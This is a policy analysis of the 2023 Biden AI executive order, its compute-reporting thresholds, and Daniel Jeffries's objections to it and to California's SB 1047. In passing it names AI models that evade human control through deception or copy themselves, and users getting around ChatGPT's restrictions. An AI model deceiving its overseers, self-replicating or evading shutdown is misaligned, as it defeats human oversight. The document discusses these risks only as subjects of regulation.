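# Daniel Jeffries on the 2023 Biden AI executive order and compute thresholds

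## What the executive order required and where its compute threshold lay

Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, a directive on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. Much of it instructed federal agencies on subjects including visas, patents and the labeling of synthetic images. Section 4.2 required the developers of the largest AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, to tell the government what they were building. Policy researchers call this kind of limit a compute threshold, an amount of training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) above which a legal duty applies. It was the first working example of one, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. Donald Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025.

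Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer and company founder who campaigns for open source AI, responded to the order within days, and in 2024 he attacked a California bill that used the same compute threshold. He began working with Linux, the free operating system, in 1998. He later joined Red Hat, a company built on Linux, which had 1,400 people when he started, as he recalls in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. He became director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, a group of machine-learning startups formed in February 2021, and in VentureBeat's *Band of AI startups launch rebel alliance for interoperability* he called it a "rebel alliance against the empire", meaning the big cloud providers. By May 2023 he was the Alliance's managing director and had left Stability AI, a maker of open models, where he had been chief intelligence officer, according to the Open Source Startup Podcast's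 *Open Source Foundation Models for Generative AI* (2023). He also writes a newsletter, *Future History*, and by December 2024 he was running Kentauros AI, which he founded, according to the notes to TWIML AI's *Why Agents Are Stupid & What We Can Do About It* (2024).

### Who had to report, and what

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports from two groups.

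The first group was companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them. The order defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. It gave three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse requests for help making a weapon.

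These companies owed the government information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- any current or planned work to train such a model, including the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them against theft;
- how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what the company had done about the results.

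The tests were to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. Under that wording, a company that had not run such tests had no results to hand over.

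Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government, but they did not have to pass a test or get official approval before training or releasing a model. The requirement was still more than a formality, because developers had to disclose planned training and describe their security arrangements.

The second, wider group was any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster." They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not anyone was training a large model on it.

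A separate provision dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to tell Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report and name any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

### The three triggers

The definition of a dual-use foundation model has an obvious practical problem, which is that nobody can test what a model does before it exists. So section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions that would decide who reported. Until the Secretary did so, three numbers applied:

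- **Models in general:** more than 10^26 operations in training.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data** (DNA or protein sequences, for example): more than 10^23 operations, a line a thousand times lower.
- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations *per second*, in machines that sit in one data center and share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

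The numbers were placeholders that the Secretary of Commerce was to replace after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary was then to update the new ones "as needed on a regular basis". These changes didn't require a vote in Congress or a new order from the president.

The first two triggers are total numbers of operations, and the third is a speed. Press reports sometimes confused the two, which is easy to do because "FLOPs" can stand for floating-point operations and "FLOPS" for floating-point operations per second. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. The order also counted whole-number operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by changing number format.) *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares the total to the distance a car has traveled.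 A cluster running at its full 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum, which raises the time to 29 days. At that rate, a cluster a tenth the size would take about 290 days, and its owner would have to report the model but not the cluster.

### How far away 10^26 was

For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a standard approximation gives the total:

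training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Take Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 as an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

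6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23

That is about 120 times below the general threshold. To cross it with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, Meta would have had to multiply both by about 11, training a model of about 760 billion parameters on 22 trillion tokens. If Meta had spent the compute it actually used mainly on protein or DNA sequences, the model would have been more than eight times above the biological threshold.

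Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in March 2024 what it would cost to reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* assumes Nvidia's H100 chips, then the newest, running at 40% efficiency and renting for $2 an hour. The run would take about 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, or $104 million after Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs. For the older A100 chips, with somewhat different assumptions, he got $119 million before any such allowance. By the same A100 arithmetic, Llama 2's 8.4 × 10^23 operations come to roughly $1 million of chip time. Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, though he expected some would. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25, which he estimated would cost about $10 million to reach, and he expected it to cover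 many more firms than its drafters had anticipated.

None of these figures includes salaries, data or experiments before the final run, so they understate the cost of building a model from scratch. They still show that only a handful of very well-funded developers were within range of the threshold in late 2023, and that a startup adapting somebody else's model was not.

### Why count compute at all

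Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* lays out the general case at length. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training begins, so it can estimate the total compute in advance, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. A capability test can't be run until there is a model. Compute is also a number, which leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "serious risk to security". And because large amounts of compute are so expensive, a high threshold excludes universities, small companies and individual researchers without a written exemption.

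A compute threshold is relevant only if compute affects what a model can do. The evidence for that link comes from scaling laws, the measured relationship between the resources used in training and the error in a model's predictions. As developers add compute, parameters and data, error falls fairly smoothly, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives credit only for perfect answers makes steady improvement look sudden. The article responds that perfect answers are often what counts, as in arithmetic and driving. Either way, a regulator who knows only the compute total can guess roughly how capable a model is, but not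 which dangerous things it can do.

The harder problem is that the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. Researchers estimate that improvements in algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need only 10^25 about two and a half years later, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a developer's typical training run becomes ten times larger in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while missing smaller models with capabilities that once required much more compute.

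Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, exposes another gap in the threshold because it can add a good deal of capability with very little compute. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on another billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, a two-thousandth of what Meta had already used. The order also did not explain how to count fine-tuning. It defined floating-point and integer operations but not training, and researchers have no agreed standard either. Most estimates cover only the final run of the main training phase, while the EU's law also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. This made the order ambiguous for open models. If a company published a model above 10^26 operations and a small firm fine-tuned it, the order could be read either way on whether the small firm's model was "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. The ambiguity had no practical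 effect in 2023 because Llama 2 was so far below the threshold.

The threshold did not count the compute a model uses after training, each time it answers. That mattered less in 2023 than it did a year later, when OpenAI and others began to get markedly better results by letting models work through long chains of reasoning before answering. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can now perform very differently depending on how long they reason.

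*The Role of Compute Thresholds* concedes most of these weaknesses and concludes that a threshold should be a first filter that triggers a closer look, with some mechanism for keeping it current. Section 4.2 fits that description reasonably well, because crossing the threshold led to a report and Commerce could change the threshold. The same number would be much harder to defend if models above it were banned.

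### Open-weight models and small developers

Section 4.6 of Biden's order dealt separately with open-weight models. It recognized "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" when a developer posts a powerful model's weights on the internet, and singled out the risk that users can remove the safeguards. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with recommendations. The consultation was to cover the dangers of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits to research (including safety research), and possible "voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" for managing the risks and benefits.

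Section 4.6 did not ban anything or create a license, but it included regulation among the options for the report. For a second study, section 4.4 asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. An advocate of open models would notice the word "publication" in that list.

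The reporting requirement made no exception for open weights. A company planning to publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to file the same reports as one planning to keep its model private. These included an account of how the company protected the weights, even though it intended to release them.

The order's stated policy on competition was to support small developers, and it listed dominant firms' control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data as a risk to them. Under Section 5.3, every agency writing AI rules had to use its existing powers to promote competition. How much this would have helped a small company depended on what the agencies did.

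## Jeffries's response in October and November 2023

In the days after Biden signed the order, Jeffries posted on X urging people to sign a joint statement on AI safety and openness from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. He explained his views at much greater length in his newsletter essay *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. The essay mentions neither the order nor any compute threshold, and none of his known posts from those weeks discusses the 10^26 figure.

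The essay may not be a response to the order. Jeremy Malcolm (2023) replied to a forwarded copy on nettime, a mailing list for internet criticism, at 03:39 Central European Time on October 31, which was 10:39 p.m. in Washington on October 30, the day Biden signed the order. Jeffries had therefore published the essay by that evening, and quite possibly before the order existed. He doesn't describe the order's rule, so he can't have misdescribed it, but one can still ask whether his objections apply to a duty to report.

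### The statement he wanted people to sign

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is a few paragraphs long and has 1,821 signatures. The signatories admit that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but say that proprietary technology has the same problems. They argue that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer, and warn that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition.

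They asked for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, that would:

- help independent researchers understand what AI can do and what harm it causes;
- increase public scrutiny, partly by helping regulators adopt tools "to monitor large scale AI systems";
- make it easier for new developers of responsible AI to enter the field.

The second aim makes the statement hard to use as an argument against section 4.2, because regulators can't monitor large systems they don't know about, and they would have learned which systems existed through the reporting requirement. The signatories don't mention the order, licensing or thresholds, and they say they disagree among themselves about how developers should manage and release open models. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, thought the order was fairly good for openness. Jeffries's support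 for the statement shows that he agreed with the general case for open AI, but not what he thought about reporting.

### Licensing and the companies that would profit

In the essay, Jeffries describes a loose coalition that wants to outlaw open source AI, and he thinks some of its members would make money from a ban. His main example is the founder of Inflection AI, a company with 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Jeffries, this founder and a few other prominent AI figures want the government to license model makers so that nobody can compete with them. He calls this regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to hold back competitors.

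The argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Getting a license takes time and money, which a company with a legal department can spare more easily than a startup can. Developers who post weights for download also can't promise a licensing authority that strangers won't alter or misuse the model. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani accept much of this in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. They call licensing and liability "inimical to openness" and think serious enough liability would amount to a ban on releasing weights. They also doubt licensing would work for long, because as training a model to a given level gets cheaper, more people can do it, and the authority would need ever more intrusive surveillance to find them.

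The threat Jeffries described had a basis in real proposals. Those that Narayanan and colleagues reviewed included a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that called for both licenses and liability. They also cited a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, that supported licensing and in some cases recommended that developers not release their models.

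Biden's order did not require licenses or impose liability, and every open model at the time was well below the threshold. For a company that did cross it, a report would have cost little compared with the training run. So the capture argument is weak against section 4.2 as Biden signed it, though it is strong against a license. It could become stronger if the reports proved burdensome. Narayanan and colleagues expected that developers would then try to stay just under the threshold, which might lead to a milder version of what Jeffries feared, a two-tier market in which only some companies built models without worrying about size.

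Jeffries adds that the companies he accuses owe much of their success to work that others shared openly. OpenAI relied on the Transformer, a model design that Google researchers had published, and on Kubernetes, open source software for running programs across many machines. Its image generator DALL-E 3 used a component from the team behind Stable Diffusion, an open image model. These are good reasons not to restrict the publication of research.

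They are weaker evidence that openness keeps markets competitive. In an almost line-by-line reply to the essay, the nettime contributor lynx (2023) pointed to Android, where Google took software that thousands of people had written in the open, added a small proprietary layer and kept most of the benefit. Jeffries considers the freedom to build closed products on open foundations part of the beauty of open source, while lynx thinks it is how the dominant companies stay dominant.

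The order did offer smaller players some direct help by telling the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which was meant to narrow the gap in computing resources between universities and industry. Narayanan and colleagues welcomed this but wanted much more, ideally a publicly funded project, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, to build open models as good as the leading commercial ones.

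### Whether openness exposes flaws

When Jeffries was selling Linux at Red Hat, system administrators told him that only proprietary systems could be secure. He says Linux now runs every major cloud service and almost every supercomputer. He thinks the people warning about open AI models will turn out just as wrong, because more people can inspect and repair open software. The best encryption algorithms are public for the same reason, and the US government was developing its new quantum-resistant encryption standard in public. He also credits open source researchers with leading work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

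In a comment under the essay, a reader pointed out a serious problem with the comparison. A programmer can read Linux's source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. The reader compared an open-weight model to a free program without its source code, which people can use as they like but can't rebuild from scratch. Few developers of "open source" models released their training code and data, and some models, including Meta's Llama, came with licenses that don't meet the usual definition of open source. The reader asked whether Jeffries was defending open weights or true open source.

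The essay gives only a partial answer. Jeffries complains that his opponents want to stop companies releasing "the weights and the datasets and the papers", which suggests he wants all three released. But his examples of what openness achieves come mostly from software with public source code. Outsiders who have the weights can run experiments that they couldn't run through a company's website, so his point about interpretability still holds. But that doesn't mean a thousand people looking at the weights will spot a dangerous ability as they might spot a bug in source code.

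The encryption example has a further limit. An encryption algorithm is safe to publish because its users keep a separate secret, the key, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the whole thing. If somebody then finds a flaw, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old copies. lynx argued similarly that technology in general is very hard to take back worldwide once it is out, and also denied that open source had made the world safer. The point about recall is better than the denial, which is as sweeping as the claim it answers and comes with little evidence about software security.

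Neither side of this dispute offers a strong objection to a reporting rule, because section 4.2 let a company publish its weights after filing its reports. Jeffries's case for openness could support asking for more disclosure. Narayanan and colleagues criticized the order for having no transparency requirements on training data, the labor behind it or how people use the models. The reporting rule did not require companies to publish their test results.

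### Institutions that leak or go bad

Jeffries doesn't believe any company or agency can be trusted to guard AI for everyone else. Equifax, one of the three big American credit-reporting companies, leaked the personal information of about half the country by his count, and it still collects such information. He also thinks institutions become less trustworthy over time. A government could staff an environmental protection agency with good people, and later leaders could fill it with people who don't care about the environment. Putting a model behind a company's firewall therefore doesn't mean that it will stay there, or that the people in charge will stay trustworthy.

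Jeffries is right that companies get robbed, but it is not obvious that this favors open release. If a stolen model would be dangerous, publishing the same model gives it to the thief and everyone else immediately. Jeffries needs to show that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but he mostly asserts that spreading intelligence makes the world safer. Narayanan and colleagues offer better support, at least for cybersecurity. Tools that find software flaws automatically have favored defenders, who can run them and fix the bugs before shipping.

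Section 4.2 addressed much the same concern about theft that Jeffries's examples suggest, by requiring developers to describe how they protected their model weights. The reports themselves would have been worth stealing, because they would have given the government details of the largest training projects and their security. This is a valid objection to a reporting rule. Jeffries doesn't make it, although his list of breaches supports it.

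### Learning from use

Jeffries also argues that developers can't discover a technology's faults until the public uses it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, people immediately found ways around its restrictions and posted its mistakes on social media, and the company used what they found to improve it. Before that, OpenAI had worried most about people using GPT-3 for political disinformation. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Fortune that the most common abuse turned out to be advertising spam. The company also hadn't foreseen that people would want to write programs with its models.

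These examples are good evidence that laboratory testing misses things, but poor evidence for open weights, because ChatGPT was a closed product. OpenAI could watch how people abused it and change it for everybody at once, which the maker of a downloaded model can't do. The disinformation example is also less reassuring than he suggests. lynx proposed that spammers tend to adopt a new technology early and political manipulators later, but gave only a few informal examples. Even if that theory is wrong, the most common misuse in a product's first years may not be the most harmful one.

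Biden's order did not require models to meet a safety standard before release, so a developer could report its test results, release the model and learn about any remaining problems from its users. Jeffries's argument would have been a strong reply if the order had required companies to prove their models safe before release, since no such proof is possible.

### Extinction estimates and the rules he accepts

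Jeffries is most scornful about estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. He says that the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of this outcome, puts it at 95%. But the words he quotes are about a debate over whether the chance is closer to 20% or 95%. His main complaint, which applies to both numbers, is that no statistical model or formula produces them, so he regards them as feelings. He compares the people who believe such estimates to a cult and refuses to debate them on the merits.

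He is right that such numbers are judgments and not measurements. But the lack of a formula doesn't make the danger small, and his own conclusion that AI is "a risk worth taking" has no formula either. In his comparison with driving, he can say that an American has a 1 in 93 chance of dying in a car accident because many such deaths have been counted. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. People also choose to get into a car, whereas an extinction would include people who never agreed to the risk.

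None of this was the stated basis of the order. Narayanan and colleagues noted that it mentions neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). The order did cover models that might evade human control, but someone could favor reports on weapons and cyberattack risks even if they thought there was no chance of extinction.

Malcolm supported the essay but thought it had missed one of the biggest reasons people wanted to restrict open models, which was that users could generate sexualized images of children with them. He said that 50 US attorneys general and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection body, had called for bans on open source AI. This supports Jeffries's claim that open models were under attack, but the fear behind the calls for bans had nothing to do with made-up probabilities and little to do with section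 4.2.

Jeffries accepts some regulation. He thinks that makers of self-driving cars should meet a higher standard of interpretability and risk assessment, because a car can kill someone. He objects when legislators put very different products in the same category. His example is the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, which he says treated social media recommendation algorithms as "high risk" along with self-driving cars. He wants short, clear laws, and he points out that nobody bans Photoshop or kitchen knives because a few people misuse them.

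Much of Biden's order fits that preference for dealing with specific dangers. Narayanan and colleagues praised its emphasis on protecting what attackers might target. For example, it called for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers better, and for the use of AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Section 4.2 was different because it applied to a model before anyone had used it. Someone with Jeffries's view of kitchen knives might object to that, but he doesn't apply the principle to training compute in the essay.

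### Could reporting lead to licensing?

The best argument against the reporting requirement was that it could lead to licensing. To license AI developers, a government first has to define which models count and find out who is training them. Section 4.2 did both, and Commerce could change the threshold on its own. Once officials had a legal definition and a list of developers, adding a duty to pass a test would be easier than starting from nothing.

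The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, took this seriously even though he supported the order and worries about extinction. After reading all of it, he concluded that it mostly required reports, largely from government employees, and that developers who reported could otherwise do what they wanted. He thought the threshold was reasonable and conservative. He also called the order a prelude to possible government action, and listed requirements that might come later, including safety measures for large models, watermarks on AI output and limits on foreign access to computing power. He wrote that anyone who never wanted the government to regulate AI and wasn't worried about the most advanced models should be sad about the order.

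Narayanan and colleagues likewise said the registry "might be a stepping stone" to licensing or liability. They also saw a more benign use for it, since the reports together could give officials a better picture of the risks. They doubted that a compute threshold could identify which individual models were dangerous, and they read the order as leaving fine-tuned versions of open models unregistered. If they were right, the registry would have been a poor basis for licensing open models without substantial new rule-making.

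The strength of this worry depends on how likely the later steps were. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had already proposed licenses in their framework, so the fear was reasonable. But a senator's proposal isn't a law, and officials can also use reports to learn that a danger is smaller than they thought. If the possibility of later abuse were enough to reject a rule, the government could hardly collect information about any industry.

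Jeffries doesn't make this argument in the essay. He comes closest when he says that institutions are hard to remove once they have power and that the people running them change. That would be a reason to limit what Commerce could do with the reports under section 4.2 and to require Congress to approve any stricter duty, but it would not show that the reports shut anyone out of AI.

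## Jeffries's 2024 attack on a California bill with the same threshold

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill used the federal order's figures of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. Biden had asked developers of models above the first figure for reports, while Wiener wanted them to take safety precautions and face lawsuits if they didn't. Jeffries attacked the bill in a long post on X on May 26.

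### What a developer above the threshold would owe

Legislators had already amended the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) five times by then, most recently on May 16. Before training a model above the threshold, a developer had to:

- protect the weights against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut the model down promptly;
- write and follow a safety protocol, including the tests it would run and the results that would count as safe;
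- hold off training if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model, or a modified version of it, to cause a "critical harm".

The bill defined critical harms as mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million, crimes by an AI acting on its own that did as much damage, and threats of similar severity. A second set of duties applied before release. A developer could avoid most of these duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model was dangerous or close to it.

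The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations. The California Legislature's June 5 text also allowed a court to award damages, or to order the developer to delete the model if the model had hurt someone or was about to.

A badly placed threshold does more harm when liability is attached to it. Under the federal order, the maker of a harmless model above 10^26 operations would have had to file some paperwork. Under SB 1047, the maker would have had to show that the model was harmless or take on the full set of duties. A threshold that can't be used to tell which models are dangerous may be good enough for deciding who files a report, but not for deciding who can be sued. In the bill's favor, crossing the threshold was not an offense, and makers of harmless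 models could use the exemption to avoid the full duties.

### The three aims

Jeffries says the bill had three goals: to let only a few companies, under a special government agency, create advanced AI; to destroy open source AI; and to make developers liable forever for "any misuse or crime" involving their models.

The first claim is partly right. The bill created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance and review developers' certifications, but developers assessed their own models and didn't need the Division's permission. At a town hall, Wiener said he had rejected proposals to license large training runs, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, also says the bill didn't create a licensing regime. But the committee proposed requiring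 developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model, which is close to a license. The final bill kept annual audits but didn't require a certificate for release.

"Any misuse or crime" in the third claim is an overstatement, because a developer would have been liable only for breaking one of the bill's duties, and those duties concerned catastrophes. A scammer who cloned someone's voice with the model would not have made its developer liable. "Forever" has more basis, because the final bill required a developer to send the attorney general a yearly statement for as long as its model remained in public use, and a company that has published a model's weights can't end that use.

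His second claim, about open source, rests on two clauses.

### The shutdown clause

The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Jeffries calls this a remote kill switch and a de facto ban on advanced open models, because a developer can't switch off copies on strangers' computers.

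Supporters did not read the clause as a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* lists this claim among the "dumb" objections, because a company only had to be able to shut down copies still in its possession. Wiener described the requirement the same way at the town hall and promised to clarify the text.

The wording supports Jeffries more than that suggests. The bill defined "person" to include any individual or company, and it separately defined "developer", a term the drafters could have used here. But if the clause covered every privately owned computer in the world, the words about custody and control would add very little. The supporters' reading fits the clause as a whole better, but a company about to publish an expensive model could not have safely relied on it. Jeffries had found a defect in the clause, though he was wrong to treat his reading as the only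 possible one.

### The fine-tuning clause

Under the second clause Jeffries discusses, a model had a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities" had fine-tuned it. He concludes that the original maker of a model is liable if someone else fine-tunes it into something dangerous.

That clause only sets a standard for testing, under which experts should try to bring out a model's hidden abilities before the developer calls it safe. This is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because outsiders will modify it.

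Other parts of the bill, which Jeffries doesn't quote, support him better. The bill required a developer, before releasing a model, to have reasonable safeguards against people turning it into a derivative that caused critical harm, and to withhold the model if there was an unreasonable risk of this. A company that published a model's weights would have needed safeguards that still worked after other people fine-tuned the model.

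The Assembly committee doubted that developers could do this. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the leaked figure. The May version of the bill also set no limit on how much fine-tuning someone else could do before the original developer stopped being responsible.

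Jeffries says the sponsors falsely claimed in their talking points that the bill protected fine-tuned models. The bill did exempt people who fine-tuned someone else's model from most of its duties, but it left the original developer responsible for what those people made. The risk therefore fell on the company deciding whether to publish the model.

He is also right that the bill's open source advisory committee offered little protection. It could suggest tax credits only for open models that the bill didn't cover, and it could not block a rule.

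### The accusation against Hendrycks

Much of the post is about Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. Jeffries calls him "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous" and accuses him of lying about what the bill would do to open source. His evidence is that Hendrycks puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 80% and that the talking points don't match the bill as Jeffries reads it.

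This does not show that Hendrycks lied. His estimate was public, and Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* also cites it to explain why the bill was so strict. It is fair to say that someone with that belief would accept serious harm to open source. But Hendrycks may have sincerely shared Wiener's reading of the shutdown clause, and legislators soon rewrote the clause to match that reading.

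*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes what Hendrycks told Bloomberg about the bill. He said the bill was about national security, particularly critical infrastructure, and that most companies were already testing their models to comply with Biden's order. The bill would put this into law, where a future administration couldn't rescind it. This was a good reason to want a statute, but his account made the bill sound closer to the order than it was, since the order did not require a shutdown capability or forbid the release of a risky model.

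### What the amendments changed

Legislators revised the bill heavily between June and August 2024.

| | When Jeffries posted | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size | Over 10^26 operations *and* over $100 million in computing costs |
| **Shutdown** | Copies in the possession of "a person" | Copies the developer controls |
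| **When a fine-tuner takes on the duties** | No set point | At 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| **Safety standard** | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger, to get the exemption | Take reasonable care; no exemption |
| **Perjury** | Applied to safety certifications | Removed |
| **Oversight** | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency and a nine-member board |

The shutdown amendment fully met Jeffries's objection. By the final version of the bill, a developer did not have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

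The $100 million test excluded cheaper models, but the removal of a performance test at the same time may have mattered more. Under the May version, a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations could be covered if it performed as well as a 2024 model trained with that much. As algorithms improved, this rule would have applied to smaller and smaller developers. That was probably the best argument that the bill would eventually reach ordinary open source projects, but Jeffries doesn't make it in the post.

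The cost test could also exempt models above the compute threshold. At $2 an hour, the rate used in Jack Clark's $69 million estimate, a developer could have used about 1.45 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied, and more as computing got cheaper. At $2.90 an hour, a model would have met both tests at about the same point.

Liability for fine-tuned models is harder to settle. Calvin, the Action Fund's lawyer, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no obligations. The original developer would be liable for a modified model only if its own model had "materially enabled" the harm, and not if an attacker could have built something equally dangerous without it. Consumer Watchdog, by contrast, stresses that below $10 million, responsibility rests with the original model's developer.

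The California Legislature's final text defines a derivative to include copies that someone fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Taken literally, that leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, which is the case Jeffries worried about most. This looks like a drafting mistake, since supporters described the rule as covering copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million.

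The bill no longer contained the clause Jeffries quoted about hazardous capabilities, but developers still had to test for the effects of later modifications and take reasonable care that derivatives of their models didn't cause catastrophes. One factor in judging that care was how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies making similarly powerful models. If those companies kept their weights private and monitored every user, an open developer could have looked careless by comparison.

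The bill could still have discouraged companies from publishing their largest models. Brooks (2024) made this argument in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* after the August changes. He was head of public policy at Stability AI, Jeffries's former employer, and he thought the bill might suppress open releases "unintentionally". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* had earlier predicted that the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier without banning existing ones. Both objections are easier to defend than the claim of a plot to destroy open source. They are also consistent with the Assembly committee's estimate that the most advanced models of mid-2024 were at about a tenth of the compute threshold.

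### The number or the duties

Jeffries's post never mentions 10^26 or training compute. In July, after the bill's first amendments, he told Fortune that "the essence of the bill remains the same". He objected to the perjury provision, which legislators removed in August, and to vague standards, which they only partly fixed by adopting the familiar legal test of reasonable care. He also complained that officials "could move the threshold up or down". Starting in 2027, officials could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million test.

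Jeffries is objecting here to how easily the threshold could be changed. He doesn't say that 10^26 was too low or propose another figure. His main complaint was about how the bill treated developers above the threshold. He told Fortune he would prefer laws on particular uses, such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) suggests a related way to spare open source by regulating the deployment of models in products but not their release.

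Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, answered this at Wiener's town hall. He said that using AI to build a bioweapon is already illegal, but that this won't stop a terrorist group. For harms that large, a penalty afterwards comes too late. His reply is good on bioweapons but weak on voice scams, which the bill didn't cover. It also doesn't show that the developer of an open model could have prevented the attack, except by not publishing the model.

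### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to choosing models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

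Jeffries would have agreed with much of the second complaint, because he also wanted rules that depended on how people used AI. But Newsom did not mention open source, and he rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and said California might have to act without Congress. Newsom's first complaint was that the threshold covered too little. A legislature could have answered it by extending the same duties to small models, but then the duties would have applied to the startups and university researchers that a threshold of 10^26 exempted.

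## The repeal in January 2025 and what happened to thresholds and open models

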